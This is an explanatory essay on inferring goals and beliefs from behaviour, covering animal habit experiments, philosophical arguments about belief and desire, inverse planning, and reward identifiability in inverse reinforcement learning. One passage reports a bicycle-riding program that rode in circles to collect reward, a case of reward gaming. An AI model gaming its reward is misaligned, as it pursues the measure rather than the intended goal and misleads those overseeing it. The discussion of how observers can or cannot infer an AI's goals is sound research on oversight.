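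Dickinson argued in 1985 that a rat's pressing becomes a habit when the rat no longer experiences how its food supply varies with its pressing, not because of repetition itself. Practice has this effect because a well-practised rat presses steadily. Training can produce the same effect sooner if pressing faster gains the rat little extra food. When food comes after a certain number of presses, a rat that presses twice as fast eats twice as often, but when food comes for the first press after a random delay, presses during the delay are wasted. Schedules with random delays tend to produce habits, though not always.

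Two animals could therefore press equally often but differ in what controls the pressing. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, 11 rats had received repeated doses of cocaine and 11 had not. Both groups then learned to press for a new kind of pellet. Their pressing did not differ reliably during training, and they averaged 308 and 394 presses on the last day. Devaluation then showed that the cocaine group's pressing was habitual.

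Klossek and colleagues matched two groups even more closely in a 2011 experiment described in the lecture notes *Keyboard Shortcuts?*. Participants learned two actions, each of which played a different clip. During training, one group could choose between the actions, while the other had only one available at a time. Both groups performed each action equally often, so counting their responses would not have told them apart. The experimenters then showed everybody the first clip until they were tired of it. When both actions were available, the choice group favoured the action that played the other clip, but the single-action group used the two equally.

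Extended training does not reliably produce habits even in rodents, however, and Chevée and colleagues list studies on both sides. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed for alcohol were still sensitive to its devaluation after at least 100 sessions, much as they had been after 50, although some individuals became more sensitive and others less. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found that rats were insensitive to devaluation after two sessions and after eight, sensitive after 16, and insensitive again with extended training. Two sessions seem too few to build a habit by repetition. Perhaps the rats had not yet learned which action brings which food, in which case their early insensitivity has a different cause from their insensitivity after extended training.

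### Cutting the link between action and outcome

Contingency degradation tests the other half of the criterion, the belief. The food keeps its value, but the experimenter makes it available without the action. *Social Isolation in Adolescence Disrupts Cortical Development and Goal-Dependent Decision-Making in Adulthood* used two holes into which mice could poke their noses for pellets. In one session, poking the first hole delivered pellets as usual. In another, only the second hole was open, and pellets arrived at the rate the mouse had earned them before, whether or not it poked. By chance, about 7% of these pellets came within two seconds of a poke. The next day both holes were open and neither delivered any pellets. A mouse that preferred the first hole had taken account of the change.

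As in devaluation, the mouse gets no food during the final choice, so it has to rely on what it has already learned. If it is acting from habit, it should poke both holes as before.

*Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of how much an action matters:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

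The first term is the probability of the outcome if the agent acts, and the second is its probability if the agent does not. The first three rows below come from a button-pressing task with human participants, reported in *Cortical glutamate and GABA are related to compulsive behaviour*. The last row comes from *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025).

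| Condition | Reward if the person presses | Reward if not | ΔP | Effect of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 60% | 0% | 0.6 | Gains rewards |
| Partly degraded | 60% | 30% | 0.3 | Still gains rewards |
| Fully degraded | 60% | 60% | 0 | Makes no difference |
| Reversed | 60% | 90% | −0.3 | Loses rewards |

A person who wants rewards has a clear reason to stop only in the last row. Some studies have still counted continued pressing in the second row as a sign of habit. The study of obsessive-compulsive disorder found that patients understood the changed contingencies but pressed more than healthy people when pressing had become less useful. Molinero and colleagues object that the difference appeared mainly where pressing still helped. If pressing has no downside and raises the chance of a reward at all, pressing often is a sensible way to pursue the reward.

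### Evidence from brain damage

If goal-directed action and habit depend on different parts of the brain, damage to one part should remove one and spare the other. In 2003 Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau tested this in rats by damaging one of two neighbouring areas at the front of the brain, the prelimbic cortex in one group and the infralimbic cortex in another. A third group had a sham operation that left both areas intact. The rats then learned to press for food, with either limited or extended training. Before the test, the researchers let them eat their fill of the food they had been earning. In the test, pressing produced no food, and the researchers compared how much the rats pressed with how much they pressed when that food had kept its value.

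| Operation | After limited training | After extended training |
|---|---|---|
| Sham | Press less for the devalued food | Press as before |
| Prelimbic damage | Press as before | Press as before |
| Infralimbic damage | Press less for the devalued food | Press less for the devalued food |

The rats with prelimbic damage could learn to press, but their pressing did not change with the value of the food, even after limited training. Those with infralimbic damage stayed sensitive to the food's value however long they trained. Because the two injuries had opposite effects, damage to a single ability would not explain both results. The surgery came before the training, so it is unclear whether the rats with infralimbic damage never formed a habit or formed one that could not control their pressing.

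Later work extends the division to other brain regions. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* describes research linking goal-directed control in rodents to the prelimbic cortex and, deeper in the brain, the dorsomedial striatum, and habit to the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum. The human evidence comes mostly from brain scans. In one study that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with stronger connections between the human counterparts of the goal-directed regions were better at withholding responses for devalued outcomes. Those with stronger connections between the posterior putamen, which is associated with habit, and an area that prepares movement did worse.

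An animal can also meet one part of the psychologists' criterion and fail the other. Molinero and colleagues cite studies in which rats with damage to hippocampal structures ignored contingency degradation but still responded to devaluation. On a strict reading of the criterion, such a rat's pressing is a habit, even though the rat presses less when the food loses its value.

### Trying to produce habits in people

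For nearly a decade, a single experiment provided the laboratory evidence that practice turns human actions into habits. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for two snacks when certain patterns appeared on a screen. Sixteen trained for one day and 15 for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. When they returned to the keys, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group did not.

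De Wit and colleagues tried five times, between 2011 and 2016, to produce habits through extra training, and failed every time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to avoid shocks to either wrist by pressing the left or right foot pedal when a warning signal appeared. One group had two training trials for each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the student so, and counted how often the student still pressed the pedal for that wrist in a short test. They gave no shocks during the test, for the same reason that the rats got no food. Longer training did not make the useless response more persistent. Two of the other four experiments repeated Tricomi's task.

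Thirty-three trials is not much practice, but two larger attempts to repeat the three-day experiment, by Pool and colleagues at several sites and by Gera and colleagues with brain scans, also found no effect of training. In both studies, most participants in both groups kept pressing for the snack they were supposed to be tired of. Both teams concluded that the task produced habits so readily that one day of training was enough and more could add nothing.

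Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think these people still wanted the snack. Nobody had to eat the winnings during the test, and a full person may want crisps for later. Some may have stopped eating before they were full to avoid looking greedy, and some may have pressed because they were bored. The researchers therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds, which earned money. After training, they told participants that one of these would now lose money. Of 107 students, 55 had completed two blocks of training in one day and 52 had completed 12 blocks over three days.

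Both groups largely stopped pressing for the picture that cost them money. A statistical analysis grouped the students by how much they had adjusted, and put 40 of the 52 long-trained students in the cluster that adjusted more, compared with 31 of the 55 others. Habit theory predicts the opposite, and the result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone had formed a habit on the first day. The researchers suggest that the longer-trained students understood the task better.

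They also found that students who adjusted less tended to rate the devalued picture as more pleasant. The correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. These correlations are modest and come from unplanned analyses, so failed devaluation probably does not explain all the persistence. The study also had no group that used the old snack procedure for direct comparison. Still, the result makes it hard to call a person's pressing habitual without checking whether they had stopped wanting the reward.

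Contingency degradation has had no more success. Molinero and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments and analysed data from 50, 57 and 147 students. Each student practised one response for 24 two-minute blocks, or slightly fewer, and another for about six. Pressing then began to reduce the rewards. In the largest experiment, students had made each response in about 91% of the available one-second intervals during training. After the reversal, they made the much-practised response in 40% of intervals and the other in 38%. Students who kept pressing were more likely to believe that pressing still worked.

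*Reduced Glutamate Turnover in the Putamen Is Linked With Automatic Habits* reports that people addicted to cocaine kept pressing a button for money after it stopped earning them any, and that they still believed pressing it worked. The study treats this as a sign of habitual control. Molinero and colleagues would call a response based on such a belief goal-directed, and this seems right for the response itself. Someone who waits at a bus stop, not knowing that the route has closed, is still trying to catch a bus. Habit might help explain why a person fails to update the belief, but that wouldn't show that the belief plays no part in the pressing.

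### What insensitivity shows

Suppose experimenters run a devaluation test properly, and the person understands the change, no longer wants the reward, and presses anyway. This shows that the pressing is not for that reward, but it could be for something else. The woman who walks to the station for exercise would keep walking if trains became worthless to her, and she would still have a goal. To call the response a habit, experimenters must rule out the other goals it might serve, and they can do that only for the goals they think of. This is easier with a rat in a bare box, where the list of possible goals is fairly short, than with a student, who might press to please the experimenter, finish quickly or relieve boredom.

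A real habit may appear either because the link between situation and response is unusually strong or because the goal-directed control that would normally override it is weak. De Wit and colleagues point out that most devaluation tests cannot distinguish between these causes. Since extra practice made no difference in their experiments, they think the persistence of people with compulsive disorders is more likely to reflect weak goal-directed control than excessive habit.

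Passing the test does not rule out a habit either, because people may form one and suppress it when they have time to think. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that repetition did not make people persist more with unwanted responses, but did make the responses feel more automatic. Researchers have used time pressure to detect habits before people can suppress them.

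Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned which of four responses went with each of four stimuli, practising for either one session or four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct responses for two of the stimuli. When people had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, those who had practised for four days mistakenly gave the old response more often than those who had practised for one session. With longer to prepare, the difference disappeared. This is clearer evidence that practice produces habits, since people who wanted to answer correctly gave an answer they knew to be out of date. It is not quite a devaluation test, though, because the experimenters changed the correct response rather than the value of the result.

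Luque and colleagues did use devaluation. After three days of training, their participants generally chose the right response even when they had half a second or less. But they were slower to choose correctly when the outcome of the old response had lost its value, and more practice increased the delay. When they had four seconds, the extra delay disappeared. The habit showed up only in how long people took to respond, so a record of which keys they pressed would not have shown it. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) have since studied both kinds of control at once in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, by having 60 people perform actions that either matched or conflicted with a practised sequence.

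## How one action fits many pairs of goal and belief

In the experiments on habit, students were more likely to keep pressing a key that now lost them rewards if they believed that pressing still worked. In the 1950s, philosophers argued against behaviourism by pointing out that what people do depends in this way on what they believe.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a behaviourist in the loose sense demands behavioural evidence for any claim about the mind. On this view, we can't know that two states of mind differ unless the behaviour that goes with them differs. Gilbert Ryle made the stronger claim in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that a belief is a disposition to behave in various ways. For example, a gardener who expects rain leaves the watering can in the toolshed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings.

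Peter Geach objected in *Mental Acts* (1957) that a gardener who expects rain plants out his seedlings only if he wants the garden to do well. A discontented servant who wanted it ruined could expect rain just as firmly and leave the seedlings in their trays. Geach also discussed the eighteenth-century writer Samuel Johnson, who did penance in the marketplace at Uttoxeter and may have begun by standing bareheaded until a threatened shower fell. Nobody could tell from this behaviour that Johnson expected rain without knowing that he wished to do penance.

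The philosopher U. T. Place, discussing Geach, adds that the same is true of goals. A gardener who wants his seedlings to live will water them if he expects a dry evening and leave them alone if he expects rain.

In *Perceiving* (1957), Chisholm tried to define expectation with a longer definition that mentions the right circumstances but no other states of mind. He thought expectation was the most promising case. Suppose that "Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes" means that he is in a bodily state that meeting her there would satisfy, or that failing to meet her would upset. Jones might meet his aunt and take her for someone else, so the definition has to say that he recognises her. He might meet her at the station while believing that he is at the bus terminal, and be surprised, so it also has to say where he thinks he is. And if he doesn't care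 much about his aunt, or has something more urgent on his mind, meeting her may neither satisfy nor upset him. Each repair adds another belief or desire, which the definition was meant to avoid. Chisholm allowed that some simple expectations in infants and animals might escape the problem.

Place did not think the interdependence of belief and desire refuted Ryle. He compared it to Ohm's law, by which the current through a conductor depends on both the voltage and the resistance. A current of 2 amperes could come from 10 volts across 5 ohms or from 20 volts across 10 ohms. Voltage alone does not determine the current, but voltage and resistance are still real physical properties. Beliefs and desires could likewise be dispositions that produce behaviour only in combination.

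This is a good reply to Geach, though it doesn't help with Chisholm's difficulty in defining either the goal or the belief. An engineer can find an unknown resistance by applying a known voltage, but an observer of people lacks the known belief needed to find an unknown goal in the same way.

### A hand of poker

Xavier O'Rourke illustrates the problem with a single decision. Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of Texas hold 'em, a form of poker in which players combine their own two cards with five shared ones. Alice has four tens. Bob can beat her only with a straight flush, which he has only if he holds two particular cards. He has just raised the bet. Alice has no money to raise again, so she can either call (match his bet and compare hands) or fold (give him the pot).

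Alice may think Bob is very unlikely to have the two cards, or she may take his confident play as a sign that he has them. She may want to win money, or she may want to take Bob home and think he will be more receptive later in the evening if she lets him win. In the second case, she wants to lose as much as she can on this hand.

| | Thinks Bob's hand is weaker | Thinks Bob's hand is stronger |
|---|---|---|
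| Wants to win money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants to lose to Bob | Folds | Calls |

To put numbers on this, suppose the pot holds $100 and calling costs $20. If Alice thinks she has a probability *p* of winning, then calling leaves her better off than folding by an average of

100*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 120*p* − 20 dollars.

This is positive when *p* is above 1/6. At *p* = 0.95, calling gains her $94 on average, and at *p* = 0.1 it loses her $8. If she wants money, she calls in the first case and folds in the second. If she wants to lose money, she does the opposite. Someone who sees her call therefore can't tell whether she wants to gain money and expects to, or wants to lose money and expects to.

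The call rules out two of the four combinations. If the observer initially thought all four equally likely, the remaining two are still equally likely, and the chance that Alice wants money is still one half. The observer now knows which belief Alice must have for each possible goal, but is no more certain than before of her goal or her belief.

Watching Alice for longer may not reveal her goal. If she played hard for money in earlier hands, she may have wanted money, or she may have thought Bob would enjoy beating a worthy opponent at the end. If she goes home with him, she may have wanted that all along, or she may have settled for it after failing to win the money. Asking her may not work either, because people have strong reasons to lie about both poker strategy and sexual interest, and admitting to her plan could ruin it.

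Giving Alice more options, such as enough money to raise, would distinguish some of the combinations in the table. But a richer game also allows for more beliefs and goals. She might raise to trick Bob into folding, or she might want some mixture of money and Bob. The extra evidence still helps, because an explanation that needs a new assumption for every hand becomes less believable. To choose between explanations, however, the observer then needs both the record and a judgment about which explanations are plausible.

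A better way to learn Alice's goal is to control what she believes about Bob's cards. Suppose a friend secretly shows her that they are poor. She should now call if she wants money and fold if she wants Bob to win. The friend has to do it secretly because Bob would hardly enjoy winning if he knew she had let him, and Alice might then see no point in folding. She also has to trust the friend. So the test works only if the observer already knows something about her beliefs.

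### One goal, two models of the world

Suppose instead that the observer knows the agent's goal but not its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how well the observer could then use a record of the agent's behaviour to predict what it will do in new circumstances. They assumed that the agent chooses the action with the highest average utility according to its model of the world. In their main example, the agent is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, numbered 0 and 1, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Utility is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one.

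The observer here knows more than observers usually do. They know the goal and exactly how often each treatment has led to each combination of blood pressure and outcome, and they can assume that the system's beliefs about these frequencies are correct. But they can't see that patients fall into five equally common types. In the table below, blood pressure is simplified to 0 or 1, and each pair of numbers gives the outcome under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1.

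| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcomes | Outcomes at pressure 1, model A | Outcomes at pressure 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 2/5 | 2/5, 3/5 | 1/5, 4/5 | 4/5, 2/5 |

Models A and B agree completely about patients in their usual condition, for whom treatment 1 is better. Now suppose the system has to treat people who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. The models still agree about types 1 and 4, for whom the drug changes nothing, but they disagree about the other three types. Under model A, treatment 1 has an average utility of 4/5 and treatment 0 has 1/5. Under model B, treatment 1 has 2/5 and treatment 0 has 4/5. We cannot tell which model the system is using from records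 of patients who weren't taking the second drug, however many records we have.

If the system switched to treatment 0, an observer might suspect that it no longer wanted patients to recover, when it was only following model B. The women walking to the station would act differently because their goals differed, but here two systems with the same goal and the same record would act differently because their beliefs differed. So an experiment that reveals a difference in dispositions does not by itself show a difference in goals.

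An observer can sometimes still rule a decision out. Bellot and colleagues show that this is possible when some other decision would be better according to every model that fits the record. In symbols, the observer can rule out decision *d*\* if there is another decision *d* for which

min over *M* in 𝕄 of { E_M[*Y* | do(σ, *d*), *c*] − E_M[*Y* | do(σ, *d*\*), *c*] } > 0.

Here 𝕄 is the set of models that fit the record, and E_M[*Y* | …] is the average utility that model *M* predicts. The symbol σ stands for the change in circumstances, such as the second drug, and *c* for what the agent knows about the current case. The "do" means that someone brings about the change and the decision, rather than finding cases where they happen to occur.

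In the medical example, the observer can work out the minimum by hand. Patients whose pressure was already 1 show how the treatments work at that pressure, but the other patients could respond in any way. Treatment 1 succeeded at pressure 1 in 2/5 of all patients, so 2/5 is the lowest average it could have if everyone had that pressure. Treatment 0 succeeded at pressure 1 in 1/5 of all patients and might also succeed in the 3/5 whose pressure was 0, so its average could reach 4/5, which would make treatment 1 worse by 2/5. Likewise, treatment 0 could average as little as 1/5 while treatment 1 succeeded in everyone, which would make treatment 0 worse by 4/5. Since either treatment could be the worse one, the observer can't rule out either.

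The record would be more useful if the new circumstances had been common in it. Suppose nine patients in ten already had a pressure of 1, and successes at that pressure made up 80% of all patients under treatment 1 and 10% under treatment 0. With the second drug, treatment 1 would then average at least 0.8. Treatment 0 could average at most 0.2, even if it worked for everyone whose pressure had been 0, so the observer could be certain that the system would not choose it.

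Bellot and colleagues also show that records from several environments narrow the range of possible behaviour further. But if the system learns that the environment has changed in some unspecified way, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains.

They then relax the assumption that the observer knows the goal. The system may have come to care about its own notion of health, which differs somewhat from the outcome doctors measure. If the observer knows nothing about how the two relate, the observer again can't rule anything out from the record. If the system's notion agrees with at least 90% of the measured successes, treatment 1 could be worse by up to 0.64, up from 0.4, and treatment 0 by up to 0.82, up from 0.8. Uncertainty about the goal therefore adds to the uncertainty about beliefs, although here it adds little to the second figure, which was already close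 to its maximum of 1.

These limits apply to an observer who considers every model that fits the record. A doctor who knew how the second drug worked might reject model A or model B immediately. People likewise use a lot of background knowledge to work out what someone else is trying to do.

### Inferring goals by inverse planning

Planning starts from a goal and arrives at actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand one another by running this process backwards. An observer considers what a fairly rational person would do given each possible goal, and then uses Bayes' rule to combine this with how likely each goal seemed beforehand:

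P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer scales the results to make the goals' probabilities add up to 1. The last term is the prior, which is how probable the goal was before the observer saw the actions.

The term for actions allows for mistakes. In the model, a person is more likely to choose a less demanding action, and a number β sets how reliably they do so. If routes differ only in walking time, the probability of taking one is proportional to e^(−β × minutes).

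Suppose the woman comes to a crossroads on a day when she may be going to the station or to the park. If she turns left, she will reach the station in 5 minutes or the park in 6. If she turns right, the station is 7 minutes away and the park 4. With β = 1, she turns left with probability 0.88 if she is going to the station and 0.12 if she is going to the park. She turns left. What the observer should conclude depends on what else the observer assumes:

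| Prior probability of the station | Assumptions about the woman | Probability of the station after she turns left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Knows the streets, β = 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | Knows the streets, β = 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | Knows the streets, β = 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | Thinks the right-hand road is closed | 0.50 |

For the second row, the calculation is 0.1 × 0.88 ÷ (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.12), or about 0.45. In the third row, the woman is so erratic that an observer learns little from her turn. In the last row, she would turn left wherever she was going, so an observer learns nothing about her goal. An observer who thought she reliably chose the longer way would conclude that she was probably going to the park.

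Baker and colleagues tested models in which the agent sees the whole environment and has accurate beliefs about it, which leaves out cases like the last row. This assumption removes the difficulty in the poker example by fixing the belief in each pair in advance. It is reasonable for someone walking through a small maze who can see everything in it, but it would not work for Alice, whose decision depends on cards she can't see.

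Baker and colleagues point out that infinitely many goals could explain any behaviour, and that an observer can always match a path more closely by adding stops to the supposed goal. If someone wanders slightly on the way home, the observer could suppose that they wanted to pass each lamp post on the route. To avoid such explanations, the observer's prior also has to treat complicated goals as less likely.

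In an earlier experiment, people did something like this. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), showed 16 people animations of a mouse running through a simple maze to a piece of cheese. In one condition, the mouse's four runs were consistent with going straight to the cheese. In the other, the mouse seemed to go first to an unmarked point in the middle of the maze. The first run was the same in both conditions and passed through that point. After seeing that run, people in both conditions expected the mouse to take the direct route from a new starting place. In the second condition, they became more confident after each further run that the mouse would go through the middle.

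A small calculation shows why such a change can take several runs. Suppose an observer initially thinks it 20 times as likely that the mouse just wants the cheese as that it wants to reach the cheese by way of the middle. Suppose also that each detour is five times as likely if the mouse has the more complicated goal. After one detour, the observer still favours the simple goal by 4 to 1. After two, the observer favours the complicated goal by 5 to 4, and after three by 25 to 4. An observer who began at 500 to 1 would still favour the simple goal after the same three detours.

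In their 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues compared people's judgements with models that used different priors over goals. People watched figures move through mazes and rated which of three marked places each figure was heading for. In a second task, they saw a longer path and rated what the goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, they saw complete journeys and predicted the route from a new starting place. The models all planned in the same way but allowed different kinds of goals. The numbers below are correlations between the models' predictions and people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

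| What the model assumes about goals | Rating the current goal | Rating an earlier goal | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed destination | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The destination may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| There may be a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The destination is probably wherever the last step led | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first column, even the crude rule in the last row does almost as well as the best model, because most paths pointed fairly clearly at one place. The rule fails when the earlier part of a path matters. In some mazes, a gap in a wall gave a short cut to one destination. If the figure had walked around the wall instead, people thought it less likely to be heading for that destination, even when its latest steps fitted that destination as well as another.

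The effect of the prior is clearest in the last column. A model that allows only one fixed destination has to treat every detour as a mistake, so it always predicts the direct route next time, and its predictions have essentially no correlation with people's. Allowing for a stop on the way raises the correlation to 0.96 with the same planning calculation. No single prior was best in all three tasks, so people seem to consider different kinds of goals depending on what they are asked to judge.

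These experiments show that Bayesian inference describes people's judgments well. They can't show that the judgments are correct, because the figures were drawings and had no goals. Baker and colleagues also told participants that the figures were intelligent aliens and, in the first two tasks, that the aliens headed for the marked places. So participants didn't have to work out whether the figures had goals, or choose among all the goals a figure might have.

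### The lamp and the forehead

Infants may make similar inferences before they can talk. In an experiment published in 2002, György Gergely and colleagues showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, the infants got to play with the lamp. Of the 13 who had seen her with free hands, 69% used their foreheads, compared with 21% of the 14 who had seen her holding the blanket. All of them also used their hands.

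Gergely and colleagues took this to mean that the infants had judged whether the adult's action was sensible. When her hands were busy, she had an obvious reason to use her head, but that reason didn't apply to an infant with free hands. If she used her head even though her hands were free, doing so must have had some advantage. Baker and colleagues instead think the infants concluded that the adult with free hands had the more complicated goal of lighting the lamp with her head.

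In the first interpretation, the adult wants only to turn the light on and believes that her forehead works better, while in the second, she wants to use her forehead. An infant could copy her for either reason, so we cannot tell from the percentages which goal and belief the infant attributed to her.

Other researchers doubt that the infants were inferring goals at all. *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* repeated the experiment and found a similar difference. When the adult's hands were free, 10 of 14 infants copied her use of her head, compared with 4 of 14 when her hands were occupied with a blanket. But when infants had got used to the blanket beforehand, 11 of 15 copied her even though her hands were occupied. Her occupied hands still gave her a reason to use her head, so infants who were judging whether her action made sense should still have preferred to use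 their own hands. The result fits the simpler explanation that the unfamiliar blanket had distracted infants from what she did with her head.

Another explanation is that infants copy movements that match what their own bodies can do. An infant leaning forward to touch a lamp usually puts both hands on the table for support. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* describes an experiment in which the adult kept each hand on a ball on the table. Infants copied her most in this condition and in the one where her free hands rested on the table. The paper's own study also found no evidence that infants had reasoned about the action. However, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) argued in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that there are other explanations for results used to support a posture-matching theory.

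The forehead experiment is therefore weak evidence that infants infer goals. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that didn't depend on imitation, so neither the blanket nor the infants' posture could explain the result. Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed infants a circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach another object, then moved the obstacle out of the way. The infants looked longer when the circle made the same curved jump than when it went straight to the object, which suggests they expected it to take the shorter path.

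A second group of infants had first seen the same curved jump with no obstacle in the way. When tested, they looked equally long at both paths. As Baker and colleagues point out, these infants had less reason to think that the circle was simply trying to reach the object. Its goal might have been to get there by that particular curve, or it might have had no goal.

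## Whether every behaviour maximises something

An observer who infers an agent's goals by inverse planning usually sees only a few of its actions. But even an observer who knew the agent's whole policy, and so knew what it would do in every situation its environment allows, could not work out what the agent wants from that alone. Many reward functions fit any given policy, and if the observer assumes nothing about how the agent turns its goals into actions, every reward function does.

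### Different rewards, same best policy

For example, suppose the woman can be in only two places, her home and the station. At each step she can stay where she is or walk to the other place. She gets a reward of 4 for each step she waits at the station, −1 for each walk, and 0 for each step she stays at home. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward, so the discount factor, written γ, is 0.5.

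Staying at the station forever is worth 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8. Walking there from home and then staying is worth −1 + 0.5 × 8 = 3. Setting out one step later is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and never setting out is worth 0, so her best policy is to go to the station and stay there.

Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies all these totals by 10, so the best policy stays the same. Adding 5 to every reward adds 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 to every total, which doesn't change the best policy either.

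Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious change in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give each place *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and add to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ the amount

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Researchers call this potential-based shaping and use it to give a learning program hints along the way. In this example, home has a potential of 0 and the station has a potential of 10. In the table, the long-run value of a move includes everything that follows if the woman chooses well afterwards.

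| Move | Original reward | Long-run value | Shaped reward | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Walk to the station | −1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Stay at the station | 4 | 8 | −1 | −2 |
| Walk home | −1 | 0.5 | −11 | −9.5 |

With the shaped reward, the woman seems to enjoy walking to the station, dislike standing there, and dislike walking home far more. Her best policy is still to walk to the station and stay there. The differences in value between her options are also the same, 1.5 at home and 7.5 at the station, so a person who makes more mistakes when options are close in value would make them equally often with either reward.

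The reason is that the added amounts cancel. Along a path through the places *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, they come to

(γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + γ(γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + … = −Φ(*s*₀).

Each later potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The remaining term depends only on where the woman starts, which her actions can't change.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may change the best policy, unless one knows more about the environment. Klassen (2016) gives an example in lecture slides on their paper. Randløv and Alstrøm were training a program to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode round the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the reward had been based on a potential, the program would have lost by riding away whatever it gained by riding towards the goal.

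It is debatable whether the two reward functions in the table are two goals or one. One describes somebody who likes being at the station and the other somebody who likes getting there, but both rank everything that can follow from a given starting place in the same order. They disagree only about which starting place is better, and no choice the woman makes can reveal that disagreement. If she could choose where to start, that choice would be another move, and shaping would attach a reward to it that cancelled the disagreement. Unless the numbers stand for something she feels, it seems better to call the two functions descriptions of one goal.

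### What other environments reveal

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is best. If rewards belong to places and not to moves, the set in the two-place example contains every reward function that gives the station at least as much reward as home. The observer therefore can't tell whether the woman values the station more than home or, if she does, by how much.

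Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much of this ambiguity an experimenter could remove by watching the agent in other environments. They don't count multiplying every reward by 10 or adding 5 to it as a real difference, because that part of the ambiguity is only a matter of units.

Other ambiguities disappear when the environment changes. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square *y* and pass through *y* whenever that makes the route no longer. The experimenter can find out which is true by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent goes to *y* if *y* is at most four steps away and *x* is at least eleven steps away. It evidently cares about *y* too, and the distances give some idea of how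 much.

An experimenter who could arrange any environment could measure the reward of every place. The experimenter would first have the agent choose between pairs of places to find the best and the worst. The experimenter would then use gambles between those two to measure the reward of every other place, just as the gamble between the train and staying at home gave the utility of the bus. One experiment can test many places at once, so doubling the number of places adds only a couple of experiments.

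No series of experiments can rule out that an agent is indifferent to everything, because an indifferent agent may do anything, including exactly what an agent with a goal would do. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the right reward only when the agent cares about something.

Their method also depends on attaching rewards to places. If a reward can belong to a move and depend on where the move leads, changing the layout can't rule out potential-based shaping, because the sum above cancels in every layout with the same discount factor. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers an intermediate case, in which the reward depends on the place and the action but not on where the action leads. Observing the agent in two suitably different environments is then typically enough to find the reward, up to a constant.

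Economists reached similar results separately, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains one of them by counting. If an agent makes random mistakes, the observer can use their frequency to work out how close each choice was. In the two-place example, this gives two numbers, the gap at home and the gap at the station. There are four rewards to find, so two degrees of freedom remain, corresponding to the potentials of the two places. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also concludes that an agent's behaviour in one environment reveals its reward only up to such a potential, even if the observer knows how the agent plans.

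Economists often choose among the possible rewards by convention, for example by setting the reward of one action in each place to zero. If staying put is always worth 0, the woman's reward must be 3 for walking to the station and −9 for walking home. This gives the observer a single answer, but only by assuming that she gets nothing from being at the station.

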